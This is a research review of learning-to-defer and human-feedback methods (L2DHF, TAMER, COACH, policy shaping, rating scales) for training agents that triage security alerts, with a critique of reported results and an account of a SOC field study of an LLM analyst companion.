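This calculation covers only one step, whereas the real agent also counts later rewards, giving each step 70% of the weight of the one before. The priority the analyst will choose is also unknown in advance. If an alert that the predictor labelled "medium" is equally likely to be critical or normal, the average reward for catching the mistake is 5, and the break-even point is 50%.

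The formula makes the agent defer much more readily on a possible missed attack than on a possible false alarm. Suppose the predictor labels the Sunday backup "high" and the only alternative is "normal". Deferring is worthwhile only if the predictor is at least 83% likely to be wrong. At 70%, the agent should accept the label and leave the probable false alarm in the queue.

Analysts' answers teach the agent how often the predictor is wrong in different situations, but can't change the break-even points. If the designer raised q from 5 to 10, the break-even point for critical alerts would rise from 36% to 53%. The agent would then learn from the same answers to ask less often. Jalalvand and colleagues say that a SOC can adjust these values, and they did not try to find the best ones.

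*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) has a similar control for medical decisions. Deferring to a doctor earns the reward of whatever treatment the doctor chose, plus a constant that the designer can raise to encourage deferral. A poor choice by the doctor therefore lowers the reward for deferring, whereas L2DHF has no measure of whether the analyst was right.

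### The experiment

Jalalvand and colleagues tested L2DHF on UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, two public collections of network traffic with labelled attacks. They took the severity of each attack from CVSS scores, a standard scale for the seriousness of software vulnerabilities. Whether an alert was "critical" therefore depended on the type of attack, not on the machine involved. They also removed the source and destination addresses, so the models could not learn that a particular server runs backups.

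Each run simulated 12 weeks in 2,016 hourly steps, with about 400 alerts an hour. A program simulated a single analyst with 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. Alerts left when the hour's review time ran out kept the predictor's priority and were counted as unprocessed.

The fixed-threshold comparison used the same four classifiers and deferred an alert whenever fewer than three agreed. The accuracies below are for critical alerts. For the two methods that defer, they cover only processed alerts.

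| Method | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 0.841 | 0.624 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.864 | 0.600 |
| L2DHF | 0.977 | 1.000 |

In the same study, an agent with no predictor left 93.5% of alerts on the first dataset and 84.4% on the second without a priority, because it depended on the analyst for every answer.

### Checking the headline results

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 covers 348 of the 553 critical alerts. The other 205 kept the predictor's priority because the analyst had no time left. If the predictor was right about them as often as about critical alerts in general, L2DHF's accuracy on the whole queue was

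(348 + 0.624 × 205) / 553 = 0.86

The same calculation gives about 60% for the fixed threshold, which processed 450 critical alerts. L2DHF still does much better, but it would have got about one critical alert in seven wrong.

Even 86% may be too high. L2DHF sorts alerts by the predictor's priority before the agent handles them, so a critical attack labelled "normal" goes to the back of the queue. Jalalvand and colleagues examined 21 critical alerts that the predictor misclassified on this dataset, and it had labelled all of them normal. At its average error rate, the predictor would have misclassified about 208 of the 553 critical alerts, almost exactly the number that L2DHF left unprocessed. If these were largely the same alerts, L2DHF's accuracy on the whole queue was about 63%, hardly better than the predictor without an analyst.

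The sorting also makes the reported fall in missed attacks hard to interpret. L2DHF reportedly labelled 3 attacks normal, against 3,007 for the predictor. The methods were compared at the same percentage of alerts processed, which for L2DHF was 10%. The predictor's counts are about what a tenth of the entire queue would contain. The tenth that L2DHF processed came mainly from the top of a sorted queue, where alerts labelled "normal" rarely appear, so it would have contained few attacks labelled normal even if the agent had learned nothing.

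UNSW-NB15 is a better test because L2DHF processed 99.7% of its critical alerts. But on that dataset the fixed threshold processed every alert and deferred very few, while L2DHF deferred an average of 14 an hour. When the analyst is always right, each extra deferral can only raise accuracy. A fairer comparison would have both methods defer the same number of alerts, perhaps by requiring all four classifiers to agree before the fixed threshold accepts a priority.

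L2DHF had another advantage on this dataset. Because the predictor never made a mistake on normal alerts, the agent was given only the other 11% of alerts. A working SOC couldn't know in advance that every alert labelled "normal" was harmless.

The paper's most quoted workload figure, 37% fewer deferrals on UNSW-NB15, measures a drop over time, from 16 an hour in the first 500 steps to 10 in the last 500. The fixed threshold deferred fewer alerts throughout.

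Some of that fall would have happened without learning. The agent starts by choosing at random 75% of the time, to gain experience of both actions, and this share drops to about 7% by the end of the run. Half of the random choices are deferrals. Random choices alone would therefore send the analyst about 19% of the alerts that the agent handles over the first 500 steps, and 4% over the last 500.

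Even at the end, the agent asked more often than its reward seems to justify. The predictor made about 2.8 mistakes an hour on UNSW-NB15, so at most 28% of the 10 hourly deferrals could have corrected one, which is below the lowest break-even point of 36%. The remaining random choices explain part of this gap, and later rewards, which the one-step calculation leaves out, may explain the rest.

On CICIDS2017, L2DHF deferred 13 alerts an hour, compared with 16 for the fixed threshold. The paper describes this as a 19% lower workload, but L2DHF consistently left hundreds of alerts unprocessed because the analyst had run out of time. Since the analyst's 48 minutes were full, fewer deferrals mean that each one took longer, and severe alerts take longer to review.

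Deferring fewer alerts is an improvement only if the system doesn't miss more attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* therefore recommends reading the share of alerts sent to analysts together with the share of attacks missed. For L2DHF, both shares should cover the whole queue, including alerts the agent never reached.

### When the analyst is wrong

The simulated analyst read the correct priority from the dataset, so deferring an alert the predictor had got wrong always corrected the mistake. Jalalvand and colleagues explain that such systems typically need hundreds or thousands of interactions to learn, and that weeks of experiments would take skilled analysts away from their work. They acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes, especially under a heavy mental load, and that wrong answers would stay in the store with no way to revise them. They suggest a second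 review before a priority enters the store, or regular expert audits.

An unreliable analyst would also distort the reward, which depends on whether the analyst and the predictor disagree. Suppose the predictor correctly labels an intrusion "critical", the agent defers it, and a tired analyst marks it "normal". The agent earns 1 point, as if it had uncovered a false alarm. The store keeps the wrong answer and overrides the predictor on every later matching alert. The reward also encourages the agent to send similar attacks to the same analyst.

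The agent gets more points when the analyst makes the opposite mistake and rates an alert too high. Suppose an analyst catches every critical alert that the predictor missed, but also wrongly upgrades to "critical" one in ten of the alerts that the predictor got right. The agent gets 9 points for each unnecessary upgrade. Deferring then breaks even when the predictor is wrong 29% of the time instead of 36%, so the analyst's errors lead the agent to ask the analyst more often.

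Disagreement is a poor measure of error in real SOCs too. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted verdicts for analysts in a working SOC. On seven tickets, the assistant drafted a verdict of "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as benign, but only one of these was a clear mistake by the assistant. In some of the others, the analysts chose benign because the network had already blocked the traffic. L2DHF's formula would count all seven as predictor mistakes and reward the agent for deferring them.

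If analysts are fallible, sending them more alerts can reduce the number of attacks a system catches. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, calculated this effect for three detection tools and an analyst who recognises 90% of attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. The system acts automatically on any alert the analyst doesn't review.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate |
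|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review removes nearly all the false alarms, but the analyst also dismisses one in ten of the real attacks that the tools found. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the system acts automatically on alerts nobody reviews. If those alerts waited in a queue instead, reviewing fewer of them wouldn't stop more attacks. The paper uses illustrative values instead of measurements from a SOC, and its analyst reviews a random selection of alerts. A good deferral model should do better than random selection, since it would send the analyst the cases on which the tools are least reliable.

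### Mistakes on alerts that nobody reviews

L2DHF's agent gets a reward of 0 for accepting an alert's priority, whether or not the priority is right. It isn't penalized for accepting the wrong priority for an attack, and because no analyst reviews the alert, it doesn't learn that the priority was wrong.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models that answer questions and can refer them to experts. If the first few answers that experts check happen to be right, the system may rate the model as reliable and stop referring questions, so it no longer receives the labels that could correct that rating.

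The KL-PBD method groups answers by how confident the model is and estimates the model's accuracy in each group pessimistically, as the lowest value still reasonably compatible with the expert reviews so far. With 10,000 questions planned, the estimate is only about 6% after 4 correct answers out of 4, and 89% after 100 out of 100. The system therefore tends to keep asking experts until it has substantial evidence.

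It defers when the pessimistic estimate is below

1 − (cost of one more review) / (cost of a wrong answer)

The penalty for a review includes the delay it causes for later questions. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a review, the system accepts answers with an estimated accuracy of at least 90%. If a backlog raises the penalty for another review to 3, it accepts answers from 70%. Adjusting the threshold this way makes better use of experts' time than keeping it fixed, but the system then accepts less reliable answers when the experts are busiest. Saketos and colleagues tested the method on synthetic cases and on mathematical and medical questions, with experts who were always right.

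L2DHF's random choices give it some protection against stopping too early, because they occasionally send the analyst an alert that the agent would have accepted. But at the start of training, the agent would also accept the priority of more than a third of its alerts at random, including some that it would otherwise have deferred. This does no damage in a simulation, but in a working SOC it would be safer to randomise only towards deferral, so that analysts check a small random sample of the alerts that the agent would have accepted.

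Accepting a model's wrong decisions can hide attacks from analysts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested, in simulation, a language model that decided which alerts an analyst should see. The model reduced false positives from 32.7 a day to about 3. But it also closed between 21 and 31, depending on the run, of the 59 alerts for which the evidence it was given included part of an attack. This left no alerts in the analysts' queue for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection tools had found.

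### Later work and real analysts

Ndichu and colleagues place L2DHF in their lowest category of evidence because its feedback was simulated. Later research has addressed parts of the problem separately. Saketos and colleagues deal with missing labels but assume that experts make no mistakes. Aljumaily and colleagues model an analyst who can make mistakes, but they don't include learning. In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) lists adapting to experts who change over time as ongoing work.

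It would also be useful to let the second model choose between analysts, since their verdicts can differ greatly. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), the rejector either keeps the predictor's answer or picks one of several experts, within limits on their workloads. To choose well, it needs estimates of how often each expert is wrong. A SOC would have to get these from cases with a known answer, such as staged attacks, because analysts can agree and still be wrong.

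The closest work with real analysts is *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025), which presents a system that learns to automate analysts' triage decisions. Ndichu and colleagues describe it as deployed in a real SOC. That work can show whether software can reproduce analysts' decisions, but it doesn't test L2DHF's main claim. To test that claim, working analysts would need to answer the same number of questions from L2DHF and from a fixed threshold, and other analysts would need to check a random sample of the alerts each method accepted. The trial could start in shadow mode.

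## Binary and continuous feedback

In L2DHF, an analyst assigns a priority to an alert, and a fixed formula turns that priority into a reward. In other systems, a person judges the agent's behaviour directly. This feedback can be binary (one of two values, such as "right" or "wrong") or continuous (a graded value, such as a score or a slider position).

A designer has to decide what a feedback signal means before it can change a policy, and each interpretation leads to a different learning method. Suppose an agent leaves the backup server alone on Sunday and an analyst clicks "good". The click could be an example of the praise this action always gets, a sign that the action was better than the agent's usual behaviour, or one piece of evidence that the action is correct.

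Researchers have tested these methods mostly on games and robots. A limited literature search found no study that compares binary, continuous and reasoning-based feedback (feedback that includes reasons) in cyber defence, and none that trains a defence agent on real people's ratings, though such work may exist. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), people play a cyber-defence game in which they protect a six-node network against an automated attacker for 40 rounds, but they choose the defences themselves rather than rate an agent's choices. The study compares people who see only their reward, people who also see forecasts of the attack, and two automated defenders.

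### Predicting the rating

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat a person's signal as something the agent can learn to predict. Their method, TAMER, has no reward from the environment. The agent keeps a prediction H(s, a) of the rating that a person would give to action a in situation s, and normally takes the action with the highest prediction. After each rating h, it corrects the prediction. In the simplest version, the correction is

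new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + step size × (h − old H(s, a))

If the agent predicts 2 for leaving the backup server alone, the analyst gives 6, and the step size is 0.5, the prediction rises to 4. If the prediction for isolating the server is 3, the agent now leaves it alone.

TAMER doesn't add up future ratings the way ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she rates it. The agent also doesn't update when the trainer gives no signal, because she may have stopped paying attention. The same caution makes sense in a SOC, where an alert without a click is more likely unopened than approved.

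This method can teach simple tasks quickly. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, reported that agents trained by people cleared an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by their third game, about ten times faster than the best agents of the time that learned alone. But a TAMER agent stops choosing a bad action only after the trainer has marked it down often enough for another action to score higher. In Tetris, the player might lose a few lines in the meantime. On a live network, the analyst could object to isolating the backup server only after the agent had done it, unless an approval gate held the action while the analyst rated it.

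### Judging an action against the agent's usual behaviour

TAMER works best if the same action in the same situation always earns about the same rating. Knox and Stone suspected that these ratings change over time, because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

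People recruited online trained the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They rated each step on a slider from −50 (harshest punishment) to 50 (greatest reward). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, others saw an alright dog that took a safe detour, and the rest saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the three groups' ratings of the first step of that round, which was the same for everyone.

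| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points, so not every trainer can be expected to follow this pattern.

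MacGlashan and colleagues designed their own method, COACH, around this tendency. They model a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows its policy from state s onward.

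Suppose that leaving the backup server alone is worth 0, asking the backup administrator is worth −2 because it takes time, and isolating the server is worth −10. If the agent almost always isolates the server, V is about −10, and asking has an advantage of +8. Once the agent has learned to leave the server alone, V is about 0, and asking has an advantage of −2. An analyst who praises the agent for asking at first and criticises it for asking later may therefore be consistent, because the agent's usual behaviour has changed.

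The rating then changes the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, f is the person's rating, α sets the size of each change, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions being rated more often than rare ones.

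For example, a policy might have a preference score for each of two actions and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher scores higher probabilities. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of leaving the backup server alone, and α is 0.5. If it leaves the server alone and gets a rating of +1, the chance rises to 46%. A rating of +4 would raise it to 88%, and a rating of −1 would lower it to 18%, so the change depends on both the size and the sign of the rating.

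The two methods can react to the same praise in opposite ways. Suppose a TAMER agent predicts a rating of 6 for leaving the server alone and 4 for isolating it. The agent correctly leaves it alone, but the analyst has come to expect this and gives only +1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction falls from 6 to 3.5, so the agent isolates the server next time. Given the same +1, a COACH agent would become more likely to leave the server alone.

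MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They trained it with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. In the same study, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. However, one of the researchers did all the training and knew which strategies COACH could use. The controller also offered only three ratings, −1, +1 and +4, so the robot test provides little evidence about fine-grained scales.

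COACH has the opposite weakness. If an analyst gives +1 to every acceptable action, no matter how good the agent has become, COACH will keep strengthening mediocre actions whenever the agent takes them. COACH is mathematically guaranteed to reach a point where small changes no longer improve the policy, but only if ratings reflect the advantage. The dog experiment supports this assumption for the sign of ratings but doesn't show that people get the size right.

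A trainer also needs to know how the agent usually behaves to judge whether an action is better or worse than usual. The dog's trainers had seen every step, but analysts on different shifts see different parts of an agent's work. If a SOC stores their ratings for later training, it should record which version of the agent each rating refers to. Otherwise, praise for an early version's clumsy answer and criticism of the same answer from a later version will look like contradictory labels.

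### Counting signals as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), avoid treating the signal as a reward at all. In their method, a person marks an action "right" or "wrong", and the agent treats each mark as evidence about whether the action is the best one in that situation. Let C be the probability that a mark is correct and d the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

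P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

If an analyst is correct 80% of the time, one net "right" gives a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80, and two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Feedback from an analyst who is correct only 55% of the time is much weaker evidence.

| Net "right" marks (d) | P(right) if C = 0.8 | P(right) if C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

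The designer has to estimate C before using the formula, and an overestimate makes the agent overconfident. If the designer assumes 0.8 and the true figure is 0.55, the agent will be 98% sure after three "right" marks and no "wrong" ones, when it should be 65% sure. The formula can't reveal this mistake because it uses only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" marks. Fifty "right" marks and 47 "wrong" ones also give 98%, although such an even split would be very unlikely if the analyst were correct 80% of the time.

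The formula also treats each mark as independent evidence. If the same misunderstanding leads an analyst to mistake an intruder's connections for the backup on three Sundays, the agent counts it as three pieces of evidence.

In the version they tested, Griffith and colleagues assumed that only one action is right in each situation, so marking one action as right also counts against the others. The agent multiplies the resulting probabilities by those it learned from its own reward. Mujtaba and colleagues also use the term "policy shaping" for their work on cyber-defence agents, though mixing policies during an attack raises separate problems.

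Griffith and colleagues compared their method with several others on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. The traditional method, reward shaping, converts "right" into a bonus and "wrong" into a penalty. Its designer has to choose the size of the bonus, and the best size was 100 in Pac-Man but 1 in Frogger. A binary signal doesn't show how much an action matters, so the designer has to guess the size, and that guess may not work for another task.

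The figures below show how much of the possible improvement over an agent without feedback each method achieved in 300 games.

| Feedback | Game | Policy shaping | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 77% | 54% |
| After every action, always correct | Frogger | 45% | 11% |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 13% | 17% |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | Frogger | 22% | 5% |

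Policy shaping did much better with perfect feedback, but its advantage disappeared in Pac-Man when the feedback was less complete and less reliable. The feedback came from a program that read the right answers from a list and made random errors at a fixed rate. The agent knew that rate, which a SOC never would. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) nevertheless concludes from earlier research that binary judgements work better as information about the policy than as a reward.

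### How much an answer contains, and what it costs

A binary answer contains at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options. A score from 0 to 10 could contain about 3.5 bits if the person used all eleven values equally often and would give the same score again, but real ratings contain less.

Researchers have often preferred binary feedback because they expected scores to be harder to give. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) argues that giving a precise score requires understanding the task well and judging the behaviour objectively, while almost anyone can say whether an action was good or bad. *FRESH* (2020) uses binary feedback for similar reasons but adds two more options, "not sure" and "skip". The agent doesn't learn from either, but they save time and spare people from guessing. An analyst with only "attack" and "harmless" buttons would have to guess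 when she didn't know, and the system would give her guess the same weight as a verdict she was sure of.

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, compared the two signals directly. They recruited 90 online workers to watch a robot arm try to press a button. Half rated each three-second clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Each person rated 200 clips, but the second hundred were the same as the first. The researchers didn't tell the workers this, and three robotics experts who tried the test beforehand didn't notice.

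| Measure | "Good" or "bad" | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the study | 29 min 22 s | 29 min 56 s |
| Same answer to the same clip | 76.3% | 25.2% |
| Scores within 1 point | – | 58.2% |
| Scores within 2 points | – | 77.7% |
| People whose ratings changed significantly in the second half | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Average share of the other people in the group whose ratings differed significantly from one person's | 58.1% | 84.4% |

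Scoring took only 34 seconds longer over the whole study, so it added little effort, at least for an easy task. People rarely repeated a score exactly, but they came within two points about as often as the other group repeated a binary answer. That margin is generous, since it covers 3 to 7 for a score of 5, but random scores would fall within it only about 40% of the time, while random binary answers would match 50% of the time. By this measure, scores were no noisier than binary answers, though people who favour one part of the scale would match by chance more than 40% of the time.

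Repeated clips could also help a SOC estimate the C in Griffith and colleagues' formula. If each binary answer is a noisy reading of a fixed opinion, a person who gives the same answer to a repeated clip 76.3% of the time reports her opinion correctly about 86% of the time. But her opinion may be wrong, so the SOC would still need staged attacks to measure how often she is right about attacks.

### Drift and differences between people

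During Yu and colleagues' half-hour experiment, 74 of the 90 participants changed their average rating by more than 5% of the scale. The average rose for 48 of them and fell for 26. The robot behaved the same way in both halves, so the drift came from changes in people's standards and not from improvement in the robot, unlike the drift with the virtual dog, which was a response to improvement.

More people changed their feedback significantly when giving scores than when giving binary answers, and scores also differed more between people. Part of this may only reflect the finer scale. Two people who give the same action a 6 and a 9 might both click "good" on a binary scale, which would hide their disagreement without removing its cause.

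Showing people their earlier ratings can limit drift. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that displays four attempts the person has already scored that resemble the new one or have a similar predicted score. The person can revise the old scores or skip a difficult case. In a test with a few people, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button. A SOC could similarly show an analyst how she rated four comparable alerts, although this would also make it easier for her to repeat an old mistake.

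Consistency alone doesn't make someone a good teacher. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game where players look for three cards that together satisfy four rules. A wrong choice can still include some of the right cards or satisfy some of the rules. Twenty people gave partial credit for both, nine only for the right cards and seven only for the rules.

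The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each person's scores and used it to label 10 million simulated boards. They trained a separate neural network on each set of labels. The networks found the right cards on 3.2% to 100% of new boards, with an average of 62.9%. Inconsistent scoring can't explain the differences between networks because each formula always gave the same choice the same score. People who knew more about machine learning were not significantly better teachers.

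The same thing could happen with an agent that investigates alerts. One analyst might score a wrong verdict 6 out of 10 because the agent looked at the right machine, and another might score it 2 because the agent missed the stolen account. Both scores are reasonable, but they would train the agent to prioritize different things. With binary feedback, both analysts would mark the verdict "wrong", which avoids the conflict but gives the agent no credit for a nearly correct investigation. Georgiou and colleagues didn't test binary labels, so their results don't show whether binary feedback would be better.

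### Which signal trains a better agent?

Yu and colleagues also used the ratings to train the robot with TAMER. Plain scores did slightly worse than binary answers. The best results came from scores that the researchers first processed with STEADY, a filter that infers what each person means by a high or low score.

STEADY splits the person's first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group. It places each later score in whichever group keeps the two further apart, then weights it based on its position. For example, if someone rarely gives less than 6, the filter can learn to treat a 6 from that person as negative.

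The researchers trained one agent on each person's ratings and ran each agent ten times on the robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on filtered scores earned on average 4.22 more than those trained on binary answers and 5.12 more than those trained on plain scores. When the researchers counted every score above 5 as positive, the agents earned 4.99 less than with STEADY. The advantage therefore came from interpreting scores by each person's own habits, not from the longer scale alone.

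*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) also favours graded answers. Participants compared two robot behaviours by either choosing one or moving a slider to show how strongly they preferred it. The robot learned significantly better from the slider, both in simulations and with real users. Participants found choosing slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, didn't feel that the slider let them express more.

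In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They tested ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons between two attempts, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a type of action is in a type of situation, and comparisons between such descriptions. For each type, they generated 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on them, and trained an agent with that model. They repeated this with five separate datasets. They didn't test single "good" or "bad" judgements, so their closest equivalent to binary feedback is the choice between two attempts.

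With accurate feedback, the two types based on descriptions generally trained the best agents, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added errors, reward models built from ratings and comparisons lost more of their accuracy than those built from descriptions. However, a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the agent's performance. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance even with reward models that matched the true reward poorly, while a four-legged robot did badly with models that matched it well.

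These results give designers little reason to choose comparisons by default, but they don't show that any one signal is best. Combining all six types worked as well as the best single type for one running robot, but no better than the average type for a walking one. Programs with access to the true reward or to expert agents generated all of the feedback. Descriptions may look especially good because the program could calculate the average reward for a group of similar situations, which people can't do. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

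### Late outcomes, rare attacks and unequal costs

A robot's trainer sees the result of an action almost immediately. MacGlashan and colleagues allowed for reaction times of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds by linking each rating to an action the robot had taken shortly before. *DQN-TAMER* found that even delays within a game can make feedback harmful if the agent assumes each signal refers to its latest action. A SOC can avoid this problem by attaching every verdict to a case number.

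But the analyst may not know the right answer when she gives her verdict. If she marks an alert "false positive" in October and investigators trace a breach to the flagged activity in March, the system has to correct a verdict it has already learned from. This is fairly easy with Griffith and colleagues' formula, because changing one mark from "right" to "wrong" lowers d by 2. In COACH, the old rating has already influenced the policy, which has influenced the agent's later actions and the ratings they received. The team might have to restore an earlier version of the policy and retrain it.

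Real attacks are also much rarer than mistakes in a video game. If one alert in 10,000 is real, an analyst who reviews 100 alerts a day would see an attack about once every 100 working days. Nearly all of her ratings would train the agent to handle harmless alerts.

Griffith and colleagues' formula is a poor fit for such rare events because it gives every action a 50% chance of being right before an analyst has marked it. Suppose isolating a machine is the right response to only one alert in 10,000. Each net "right" mark from an analyst with C = 0.8 multiplies the odds by four, so isolation would need seven such marks to become more likely right than wrong. The original formula gives an 80% probability after one. The alerts that reach an analyst usually include a higher share of attacks, so fewer marks would be needed, but the designer would still have to include that share in the calculation.

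The best action also depends on how serious each mistake would be. Suppose the agent loses 100 points for missing an intruder on the backup server and 5 for isolating the server needlessly. An analyst with C = 0.8 has marked "leave it alone" as right on two similar alerts, so the agent assigns a 94% probability to that action being right. The expected penalty is then 0.06 × 100, or about 6 points, for leaving the server alone and 0.94 × 5, or about 4.7, for isolating it. The agent should isolate the server even though it is probably healthy. A third such mark would reduce the expected penalty for leaving it alone to about 1.5 points, making that the better choice.

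The analyst's clicks provide the probability in this calculation, but the weight given to each kind of error has to come from elsewhere, as it does in L2DHF's severity-weighted reward. A graded signal could include these weights if analysts rated a missed attack much lower than a false alarm. But if one analyst gave a missed attack −10 and another gave it −3, the agent's caution would depend on who was on duty.

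### What "false positive" and "severity 2 of 10" leave open

On Sunday, the analyst marks the backup alert "false positive". Her click doesn't record whether she would give the same verdict if the server opened the same connections on a Wednesday, or if another server opened them on a Sunday. She may have checked the backup schedule or only recognised the server's name. If the agent had proposed isolating the server, she might have wanted it to do nothing, or to ask the administrator first. A system that learns from the click has to infer these details from other cases.

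She could instead rate the alert "severity 2 of 10". This distinguishes it from an 8, but a 2 could mean either that a real intruder has reached a server that hardly matters, or that the alert is probably harmless but has a one-in-five chance of being a severity-10 disaster (0.2 × 10 = 2). In the first case, the team could remove the intruder during normal working hours. In the second, someone should look at the server immediately. The agent would treat the two cases alike because they have the same rating.

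Severity also describes the event, while TAMER and COACH require a judgement of what the agent did. An agent that correctly ignores a harmless backup should get a high rating, even though the alert's severity is low. If engineers used the severity score as the agent's rating, they would reward the agent whenever an attack was serious, even if it handled the attack badly.

Separate questions about severity, confidence and the agent's action would remove some of this ambiguity but require more clicks per alert. Even with three precise scores, the system wouldn't learn that the alert is harmless because the company runs a backup at 2 a.m. every Sunday. The analyst could explain that in one written sentence, provided the system had a way to learn from it.

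## Feedback that gives reasons

Instead of marking the Sunday alert "false positive", the analyst could write: "Benign because the backup account did it in its scheduled window; escalate for any other account." This note records an exception and its limit, which the label leaves out.

| Later alert about the same server | What the click implies | What the sentence implies |
|---|---|---|
| Backup account, Sunday at 2 a.m. | Probably harmless | Harmless |
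| Administrator's account, Sunday at 2 a.m. | Unclear | Escalate |
| Backup account, Wednesday afternoon | Unclear | The exception doesn't apply |
| Intruder using the backup account, Sunday at 2:30 a.m. | Probably harmless | Harmless, which is wrong |

The sentence fails in the last case because an intruder who has stolen the backup account's password meets both of its conditions. A colleague who reads the sentence can notice this gap, which would not be visible in a column of "false positive" labels. The colleague can then add a condition, for example that the backup software must have its own record of starting the job.

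The simplest way to pass a reason to a system is to leave it as text.

### Instructions that analysts write themselves

The best evidence from working analysts comes from the university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two doctoral students worked there as Tier 1 analysts during a 14-month field study and built an AI companion based on what they learned. In the last four months, they opened it to other experienced analysts. Six used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, though three of them accounted for 100 of those.

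The companion is a language-model agent that reads a ticket, looks up the addresses and devices involved, and drafts a report for the analyst to edit and file. All of its tools are read-only, so a bad instruction can waste an investigation but can't disconnect a server.

Analysts could change the companion's behaviour by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each ticket. The prompt covered the order in which to try the tools, when to drop a line of inquiry, and how to lay out the report. Analysts could keep several named versions and choose one for each investigation. For example, some wanted the companion to look up every outside address first, while others wanted it to identify the internal machine first and skip the other lookups if the traffic had an innocent explanation.

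A new prompt takes effect immediately because of how language models produce text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word from its weights and from all the text it has received:

P(next word | system prompt, ticket, evidence so far; weights)

Editing the prompt changes the model's output probabilities from the next investigation onwards without changing its weights. If the analyst adds her sentence about the backup on Monday, the agent can use it that day, and it stops affecting verdicts when she deletes it. Unlike an operating rule enforced by software, the sentence only makes the right verdict more likely, because the model can still misread it or give it too little importance.

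The researchers measured how much of each draft reached the final report, using a text-similarity score that ignores word order. Even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same machines and addresses as the draft.

| System prompt | Tickets | Median draft reuse | Mean draft reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Default revised by the researchers | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
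| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Analysts kept more of the text when someone had adapted the prompt to what they wanted to read, but this doesn't show that the investigations improved. The revised default changed only the report's layout, and its median was still 24 points above the original's. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion and which prompt to use, and those who wrote their own prompts may have already liked the tool more.

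The researchers had expected analysts to correct the companion in conversation, but on 91 of the 108 tickets the analysts sent no message after the opening request. They usually waited for the draft and then used it or didn't. When they did write, they most often asked for raw evidence or a different format. They gave the companion missing context on only three tickets.

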